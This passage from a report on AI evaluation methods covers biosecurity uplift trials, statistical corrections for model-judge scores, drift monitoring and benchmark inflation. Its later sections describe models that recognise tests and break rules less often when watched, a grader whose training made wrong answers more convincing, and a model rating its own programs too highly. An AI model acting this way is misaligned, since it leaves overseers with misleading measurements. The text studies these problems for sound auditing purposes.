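The result also depends on mistakes that later models may not make. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a colleague reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong fragments. According to the notebooks, only 33 had used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also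 used the right method.

Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 whose plans had seemed workable and 41% of the 29 whose plans actually were. Much of the failure therefore happened in planning, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at the lab work.

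Recent tests of the models themselves have given mixed results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that leading models still do not reliably produce complete, workable plans for assembling DNA, and that only someone who knows the experiment would notice the errors. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), however, a model did better in a real laboratory than in simulation. It wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. The researchers had shown the model the error messages until its instructions ran, while in simulation it did not always check its own work. Three runs are few, but they illustrate how a test without feedback can underestimate a model.

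### Errors in the ground truth

Experts disagree with one another, and a study can measure how much only if at least two of them judge some of the same items. METR split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers, so it could not compare their verdicts on the same change. Adding reviewers would average out their random errors but not a preference they all share, as is also true of ensembles of reward models.

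Expert predictions can't replace measured outcomes either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's completion rates. The median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%.

Small samples limit every study described here. The laboratory trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. Its participants were also mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, who may not resemble the people biosecurity researchers worry about.

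Larger samples take more time and money. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its researchers, published by METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session, by which time they no longer described the best available models.

Standards also change. Some of the human-written changes that maintainers rejected may have met the project's standards when it merged them, and METR notes that what maintainers accept may change as AI models write more code. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the sessions had ended, because participants had been given too little material to reach it realistically. They based the new threshold on what their own staff could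 achieve and set it before learning which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group. Anyone who repeats the trial with newer models will have to use the same threshold, or the completion rates will differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

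## Correcting a score with a small labelled sample

Expert review is too expensive to apply to every output, so an auditor often has a model judge's verdicts on thousands of outputs and human verdicts on only a few hundred. The judge's verdicts give a precise but biased pass rate, while the human verdicts give a much less biased rate with a wide margin of error. Several statistical methods combine the two.

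As an invented example, suppose that a judge has graded 10,000 answers and passed 80% of them. People and the judge have both graded another 400 answers, a random sample from the same source:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked right | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| People marked wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 325 | 75 | 400 |

The usual 95% margin of error for the judge's pass rate is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.8 percentage points. This margin accounts for chance in which answers were sampled, but not for the judge's mistakes. People marked only 75% of the answers in their sample as correct, so the true rate is probably several points below 80%.

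### Correction by error rates

Sensitivity is another name for the true-positive rate, here 285/300 = 0.95. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, or the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, here 60/100 = 0.60. In these terms, the identity behind Zhou's audit is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

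In the example, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 72.7%. For a judge with these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 89% of answers are right and too low when more than 89% are.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a margin of error. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. With n verdicts from the judge alone, and labels for m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

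[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The three terms in the numerator come from uncertainty about the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 79%. The labelled sample, which has only 400 answers, accounts for 94% of the variance.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was close to the value at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

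### Judges that barely separate right from wrong

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the share of right answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If J is zero, the judge passes both kinds equally often, so its pass rate gives no information about the true rate.

When J is near zero, the formula magnifies small errors. A one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1/J points, which is 1.8 points in the example but 10 points if J is 0.1. After training, Zhou's grader accepted about 96% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, so J was only about 0.05. With 20% of answers correct, a one-point error in its false-positive rate would have moved the corrected accuracy by about 15 points. If the judge in the example had passed 35% of the answers, less than its 40% false-positive rate, the formula would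 have given an impossible corrected rate of −9%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J, with its own interval, alongside any corrected score. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. It measures how much the judge overstates the pass rate in the labelled sample, then subtracts that excess from the pass rate on the large set:

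true rate = observed rate − average of (judge's verdict − person's verdict) over the labelled sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the example, the judge passed 325 of the 400 labelled answers and people passed 300. The excess is 25/400, or 6.25 points, and the estimate is 73.75%.

The variance, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give it, is the sum of two parts:

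variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's excess)/m,

where m is the number of labelled answers. The excess is +1 for each of the 40 wrong answers that the judge accepted, −1 for each of the 15 right answers that it rejected, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 55/400 − 0.0625², or 0.134. The total is therefore 0.16/10,000 + 0.134/400 = 0.000016 + 0.000334. This gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from 70.1% to 77.4%.

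The labelled sample contributes 95% of this variance. Ten times as many human labels would reduce the margin from 3.7 to 1.4 points, while ten times as many verdicts from the judge would reduce it only to 3.6.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

true rate = labelled true rate + λ × (observed rate − judge's pass rate in the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. In the example, it is about 0.65, which makes the estimate 74.2%, with a margin of error of 3.4 points.

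### Which correction is more precise

The methods give different answers for the same data because they use the labels differently:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | What must match between the labelled answers and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 75.0% | 4.2 | Share of right answers |
| Error-rate correction | 72.7% | 5.9 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73.8% | 3.7 | Judge's average excess |
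| PPI++ | 74.2% | 3.4 | Share of right answers minus λ × pass rate |

Error-rate correction is less precise here than an estimate from the labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and ignores that 75% of the random sample was right. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions.

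The choice of correction method can make a large difference to the width of the interval. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But each estimate used only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula for that many human votes alone gives a width of about 23 to 26 points. The judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, were too weak to add much information.

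An advantage of error-rate correction is that the share of right answers in the labelled sample doesn't have to match the share in the full set. Suppose the auditor had deliberately labelled 200 right and 200 wrong answers. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 190 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones, which is 67.5% of the sample, although only 50% are right. Prediction-powered inference would subtract this 17.5-point excess from the judge's pass rate on the full set and give 62.5%, about 10 points too low if the true rate is 72.7%. Error-rate correction would still give 72.7%.

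Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for error-rate correction, since people often collect labels in advance from a different mix of answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, even though they propose a competing method. When they changed the share of positive labels from about 51% to 30% or 70%, their method's estimates were off by 14 points, while error-rate correction stayed almost unbiased. PPI++ is therefore the better method when the labels come from a random sample of the answers under test. Error-rate correction suits an older or deliberately balanced set better, provided that J is well above zero and the judge's error rates are the same on that set as on the answers under test.

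### How many labels a judge can replace

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the judge's contribution as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²·(1 − m/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and N is the total number of answers, labelled or not. In the example ρ² is 0.37, so the 400 labels are worth about 623. The judge's 10,000 verdicts thus add as much precision as 223 more human labels would, and no number of further verdicts could raise the total above about 637.

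Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which adding the judge's scores to the human labels was about as useful as having one and a half times as many labels. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

Error-rate correction is worthwhile only if the judge is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time before the method can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. Such a judge that is correct 90% of the time improves precision only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an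 easier benchmark.

### Dividing the budget

An auditor who uses error-rate correction can sometimes choose how many right and wrong answers to label. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate judge the best ratio is approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

In the example this ratio is 0.71, or about 166 wrong and 234 right answers out of 400. The margin would fall from 5.9 to 5.4 points, because the random sample contained too few wrong answers to measure specificity well. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to estimate the error rates. Nobody knows which answers are wrong before people label them, so this method works best with an existing collection of labelled answers. The ordinary form of prediction-powered inference can't use a sample chosen this way, as the calculation with 200 right and 200 wrong answers shows.

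There is also a choice between buying more labels and buying more verdicts from the judge. Landesberg and Narayan derive a square-root law for this, which for prediction-powered inference becomes

labels per verdict = √(variance of the excess / variance of the verdicts) × √(cost of a verdict / cost of a label).

If a human label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the best split in the example is about nine labels per hundred verdicts, more than twice the current four. But the exact split matters little, since 450 labels and 5,000 verdicts would cost the same as the current mix and only reduce the margin from 3.7 points to 3.6. Reducing it substantially would require a larger budget for labels.

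### Calibrating graded scores

Many judges give a score, such as 7 out of 10, instead of a pass or fail. People often check how well such a judge's scores agree with human ones, then use the raw scores if agreement is high. Arawjo shows why this is unsafe with a constructed example. New writing instructions improve a system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten it. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, which almost exactly cancels the improvement. The difference in its scores is −0.08 points, even though its agreement with human scores is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

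High agreement can increase the risk of a false finding. A judge with little random error but a small consistent bias gives results that look precise, so the bias is more likely to be mistaken for a real difference between two systems. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, false findings were most common when agreement was almost perfect by the usual standards.

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected ground-truth score. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls, so a higher judge score can never translate into a lower estimate. The technique, isotonic regression, finds the non-falling curve with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. If the data contradict the required order, it averages neighbouring values:

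| Judge's score | Ground truth | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ground truth falls from 0.50 at a score of 4 to 0.40 at a score of 6, so both scores convert to the average, 0.45. The overall mean remains 0.54. An optional earlier step lets the conversion also depend on answer length, which can remove a judge's preference for long answers.

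The auditor then averages the calibrated values over all cases. To correct any remaining bias, the auditor adds the average of ground truth minus calibrated value over the labelled cases. Each calibrated value in this correction comes from a curve fitted without that case. The correction is prediction-powered inference with the calibrated value in place of the raw verdict. To estimate the margin of error, the auditor repeatedly resamples the data and refits the curve, since a different set of labels would have produced a different curve.

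In simulations by Chen and colleagues, correcting with a flexible curve gave intervals no narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference when the ground truth rose in a straight line with the judge's rating. The flexible methods gained an advantage as the relation became more curved, but the simpler corrections still gave valid intervals.

### The test on five systems

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and the scores treated as ground truth came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

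The 95% confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while those computed with the full correction contained it about 95% of the time. Both figures exclude the deliberately bad system, for which the calibration did not hold. Intervals that used the fitted calibration curve but treated it as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, so most of the uncertainty came from the small number of labels.

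With labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250 in all, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The grading cost about $4 instead of $55, not counting labels for checking the calibration. Across all sample sizes and label shares, ranking accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 91% for raw scores. Calibration thus improved the estimated levels far more than the rankings. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system, which was easy to place last.

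The test's main weakness is that its "ground truth" was another language model. The results show that a cheap OpenAI model and a few hundred labels can reproduce the average scores of an expensive OpenAI model. As with the gold reward models, any error that both models share remains in the result and isn't reflected in the confidence interval. A smaller experiment on programming problems used unit tests as ground truth. With at least 10% of cases labelled, calibration reduced the typical error by 32% to 84% for the systems whose calibration remained valid.

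In a separate comparison on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, the margin was 1.5 points for the calibrated scores and 13.6 for error-rate correction. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this partly to information lost in turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts. But they did not include PPI++, which Chen and colleagues found far more precise than error-rate correction even with such verdicts, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using graded scores.

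### The labelled cases must resemble the rest

All three methods assume that findings from the labelled cases also hold for the cases they correct. Random sampling is the best way to ensure this, but only for the set sampled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work of this kind assumes a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier results. An auditor who has people label mainly the close or surprising cases breaks that assumption. So does a developer who adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the labelled cases, because the judge will then make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of labels for such adjustments.

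Labels for one system's answers may not be valid for correcting another system's scores, even on the same prompts. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, a curve fitted to the base system's answers worked for three of the other systems but overrated the deliberately bad one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fiedler found a case in which reused labels reversed a comparison. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Error-rate correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but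 by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

Training against the judge can invalidate old labels. After training, Zhou's grader had a pass rate of 93.8%, but the true accuracy was 20%. Correcting the pass rate with the grader's error rates from before training would have given an estimate of 92%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would have subtracted the old gap between pass rate and accuracy and given 43%, which is closer but still too high.

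## Repeating the check over time and keeping it independent

Old labels can also go out of date when nobody trains against the judge. In the invented example, the judge passed 80% of the answers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and error-rate correction put the true rate at 72.7%. Suppose that the provider then updates the judge and its specificity falls to 0.30, while the answers stay exactly as good as before. The judge now passes

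0.727 × 0.95 + 0.273 × 0.70 = 0.882

of them, and an auditor who still uses the old error rates calculates

(0.882 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.876.

The pass rate has risen by 8 points, but the correction divides every change by J, so the apparent improvement is 15 points. The 95% interval, about 83% to 92%, doesn't account for this error because it also comes from the old labels. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would give 82%, which is closer but still 9 points too high. With the new specificity, the error-rate formula gives 72.7% again, so the method still works and only the labels are out of date.

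### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose a transport test, which checks whether a calibration carries over to another system or period. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the new system or period, obtains ground truth for them, and calculates for each one

residual = ground truth − calibrated score.

If the calibration still holds, the average residual differs from zero only by chance. With m cases and a residual standard deviation of s, the auditor divides the average residual by s/√m. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

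Landesberg and Narayan caught the calibration failure in their five-system experiment by checking the average residual of each of four systems. The deliberately unhelpful system failed, with an average residual of −0.31, and the other three passed. Because they ran four tests, they used a stricter significance level of 1.25% for each. All the systems had answered the same prompts, so a check for changes in the prompts would not have caught the failure.

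If a system passes, the auditor can keep using the calibration. If it fails, the auditor should recalibrate with labels from that system or decline to report its level. The ranking may still be usable. Landesberg and Narayan withheld the unhelpful system's level but kept its rank, because it came last with or without the error. An auditor could also add the average residual to the score, but Landesberg and Narayan advise against doing this by default because it corrects only the average.

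A calibrated score can pass the check and still have a large error. Suppose 100 labels give an average residual of −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference from zero is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to +0.05, so the calibrated score could be 11 points too high. Reporting the interval is better than reporting a pass. If an error of more than 5 points would matter, the whole interval should lie within 5 points of zero before anyone relies on the score.

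### How many fresh labels to collect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

labels. With a residual standard deviation of 0.4, that is about 500 labels for a 5-point shift and 125 for a 10-point shift. Halving the shift quadruples the number of labels.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend roughly 50 to 200 labels per system. At the same standard deviation, 50 labels would reliably detect only shifts of 16 points or more, and 200 labels would reliably detect only shifts of 8 points or more. Their unhelpful system was an easy case because about 13 labels are enough to detect a 31-point shift. The update in the invented example adds 8 points to the judge's overstatement, which would take about 190 labels to detect. I calculated all these numbers as if the calibration were exact, so the check needs more labels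 when the calibration is based on few.

### Errors that cancel out

The transport test checks only whether a calibration is right on average. A calibration that overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10 points will pass if long and short answers are equally common, but its scores will be too high on average once a system starts writing longer answers. A calibration that passes can also be badly wrong about the very best or worst answers, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

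Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the cases into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. Detecting a 10-point shift in every group would take about 1,250 labels, and more after adjusting for running ten tests. Checking only the two or three groups where an error would do the most harm, chosen in advance, would take fewer labels.

Pooled data can hide large local errors in practice too. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes judges that looked reasonably well calibrated across all subjects combined, but whose calibration had drifted within particular subjects. Li simulated a mild fall in quality on one topic. A single monitor for all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic did.

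### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 960 labels per check instead of 500. The auditor also has to know in advance how many checks there will be, which is rarely possible for a product that stays in use indefinitely.

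Testing after every new observation is worse. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, and applied a common industry method that tests a moving window of recent cases at the 5% significance level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams, and in 67% with a second dataset.

A cumulative-sum chart addresses this by adding up small deviations instead of judging each check alone. Suppose that an auditor labels 100 cases a week, so the standard error of the weekly average is 4 points. Let z be the week's overstatement divided by that standard error. The auditor keeps a running total,

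Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when it exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each week pulls the total back towards zero if there is no drift, while a steady overstatement of 4 points adds about 0.5 a week. A second total tracks understatement. Standard tables for normally distributed data put the average time to a false alarm at about 465 weeks, and the average time to detect the 4-point shift at about 10 weeks. Separate weekly tests at the 5% level would find the shift sooner, after about six weeks on average, but would also raise a false alarm every 20 weeks.

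Other tests remain valid whenever the auditor chooses to stop or look. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the example, the original judge accepted 40% of wrong answers. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and asks the current judge to grade answers already known to be wrong. After each one, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1.6 if the judge accepted the answer and by 0.6 if it did not. If the rate is still 40%, the average multiplier is

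0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1,

so the stake does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it ever reaches 20 at no more than 1 in 20, no matter how long the auditor continues. If the judge now accepts 70% of wrong answers, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 17 of them.

Li compared a betting test of this kind with the Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the cumulative-sum chart, on a real change of judge from one Gemini version to another. Both kept false alarms below 10%. The betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on assistant answers and 83% on summaries, while the Page–Hinkley detector caught it in 8% and 40%, respectively. The detector also needed drift-free data to set its threshold. This was one author's comparison, and Li inserted the change into existing datasets, so the size of the advantage may differ elsewhere.

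### Frozen cases and fresh cases

An alarm does not show whether the judge or the product changed, so Li keeps a set of 200 human-labeled cases and has the current judge re-grade one of them for every five new items. The cases and their labels never change, so a new pattern of scores on them must come from the judge or its settings. Re-grading also needs no new human labels.

The frozen set must be large enough, and re-graded often enough, to detect a change in the judge. With 50 cases and one re-grading for every 20 new items, Li's test detected the Gemini change in only 7% of runs. A harsher judge also lowers the product's measured score, so the alarm for the product may go off first. Li's rule therefore requires a wait before attributing the drop to the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, a wait of 50 items led to the right diagnosis in 91 of 120 runs on assistant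 answers, and a wait of 300 items did so in 110. If both alarms go off within the wait, the rule attributes the drop to the judge, so someone still has to check whether the product also got worse.

A frozen set can't detect a change in how the system's answers affect the judge. In Zhou's self-play experiment, training made wrong answers more convincing to an unchanged judge, but re-grading a set of old answers would have shown no change at all. *PromptOps* (2026) makes the same point about judges in everyday use, which can lose agreement with people because the incoming cases change. Fresh cases with new labels reveal this, so an auditor needs both sets:

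| Frozen cases, graded again | Fresh cases, newly labelled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Lower true rate, same judge error rates | The system got worse |
| Same scores | Different judge error rates | The answers changed in a way that affects the judge |
| Different scores | Different judge error rates | The judge or its settings changed |

Frozen labels can also become outdated. If people now apply a stricter standard, agreement with the old labels no longer shows that the judge is right. Li therefore recommends replacing the frozen set periodically.

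### When to check

Some changes should trigger a check immediately. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for social scientists who use models to label text, recommends rerunning a fixed audit set after any change of provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings (the rules for choosing each word of the output). For long projects, it also recommends scheduled checks, such as quarterly ones, because a provider may change something without notice.

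A busy product needs more frequent checks. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that generates short explanations of its recommendations and uses a judge to approve, revise or drop them. Every week, people label about 300 explanations. The sample covers all three decisions and includes extra explanations for newer items, where drift is most likely. With a residual standard deviation of 0.4, 300 labels would be enough to reliably detect a shift of about 6.5 points.

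The service compares how closely the judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with one another, so a week of difficult cases does not count against the judge. The judge stayed within the allowed range every week of a large trial, but that range widens when people disagree more, so the check is least sensitive in the weeks with the hardest cases. The people reading the explanations also kept finding types of failure that the agreement figures did not reveal.

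If a sample favours new items, the auditor must weight it before estimating an overall rate. If new items are 10% of the stream but half of the sample, each should count 0.2 times and each older item 1.8 times. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that the auditor selects cases at random with known probabilities, every case has some chance of selection, and the human labels are valid.

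### Effects of the test set-up

Changing the test set-up can affect a score as much as changing the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. The standard software libraries use different prompts and randomness settings.

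Scores on agent benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The largest differences came from the providers that host the models. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Causes included empty or truncated replies, output limits lower than advertised, and settings that the provider passed on incorrectly. An auditor who sees such a drop should first check for empty and truncated replies.

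Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its own scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, after which scores improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It gave the benchmark a new version number, re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Anyone who had joined the old scores to the new ones would have seen progress that came partly from the upgrade. When an old model is no longer available to re-run, the auditor can't measure how a new set-up affects its score, and the trend line should end where the set-up changed.

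### Reusing a held-out test set

Fresh labels cost money, so developers are tempted to use the same test set repeatedly. Each result they act on reveals a little about the set, even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and returns only a score. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers, then reverses all the answers in every set that scores below 50%. The sets now beat chance by an average of about 1.3 percentage points, purely by luck. A majority vote of the 100 sets combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on this test, but still 50% on any other. With 500 sets, the vote scores about 71% on this test.

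Developers who choose checkpoints by their audit results, or repeat a pass-or-fail audit until a version passes, benefit from the same kind of luck as someone who submits random answers. If the audit rejects an unacceptable version 80% of the time, a developer who submits five equally bad versions has a 67% chance that at least one passes. An audit report should therefore state how many versions were audited before the one that passed.

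*The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a way to limit how much a held-out set reveals. The method compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a slightly random threshold, the analyst receives only the training figure and learns almost nothing about the held-out set. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out figure with some noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new held-out set.

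Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* applies a similar idea to public leaderboards. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score. Few random submissions beat the margin, so the voting trick has almost nothing to work with. For k submissions and n questions, the possible error in the leading score grows in proportion to

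(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With 1,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by about 12%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting trick's advantage at first grows with the square root of the number of submissions. But the Ladder's guarantee is loose for a test this small, and neither method helps if the questions leak into the training data.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set may do less harm than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the field's most heavily used benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed, and the models that did better on the old test led by slightly more on the new one. If reuse had caused the fall, the models most closely tuned to the old test should have lost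 the most.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who helped develop both 2015 methods, has the similarly mixed view that benchmarks are broken but fixable, and have driven progress despite their faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes this view and Hardt's new book on benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), which Hardt wrote with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, points out that some developers train models on the type of question in a benchmark without using the actual questions. Writing new questions does not solve this problem, so they propose giving every model the same practice on that type of question before comparing them.

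### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also test many versions privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

The expected inflation depends on how noisy each score is. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above their true accuracy. On a test of 500 questions that each variant answers with 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the best score would be about 3.9 points too high.

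Real variants differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. If the true differences between variants are as large as the noise, the best score is about 2.8 standard errors above the average variant, but half of that lead is real, so the inflation is 1.4 standard errors. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. To remove the bias, a developer can choose the best of 27 variants with one set of questions and report its score on another set, used only once.

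### Models that recognise tests

Fresh questions do not help if the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently there. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work against their developers, showed in joint work with OpenAI that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour (cited in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

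As an invented example, suppose that a model breaks its rules in 5% of ordinary tasks. It recognises 80% of tests, and in those it breaks the rules a tenth as often. The test will measure a rate of

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

A perfect human grader would get the same figure, because the model's answers are better in the test than in real use and the grader marks them correctly. Adding labels would make the figure more precise without correcting it, so the auditor has to sample records of real use instead. Those records may contain private data, so usually only the developer can provide them.

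### Developers that grade themselves

Landesberg and Narayan found a small example of biased self-assessment in their programming experiment. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high on average. Chance alone would produce an error that large less than 1% of the time. They advise against letting a model judge itself without a transport test.

Companies face a similar problem when they design the test, run it and publish the result. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had built or checked the tasks. The 4.6-point improvement may be real, but outsiders can't tell whether it is larger than the noise or than the effect of a new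 scaffold.

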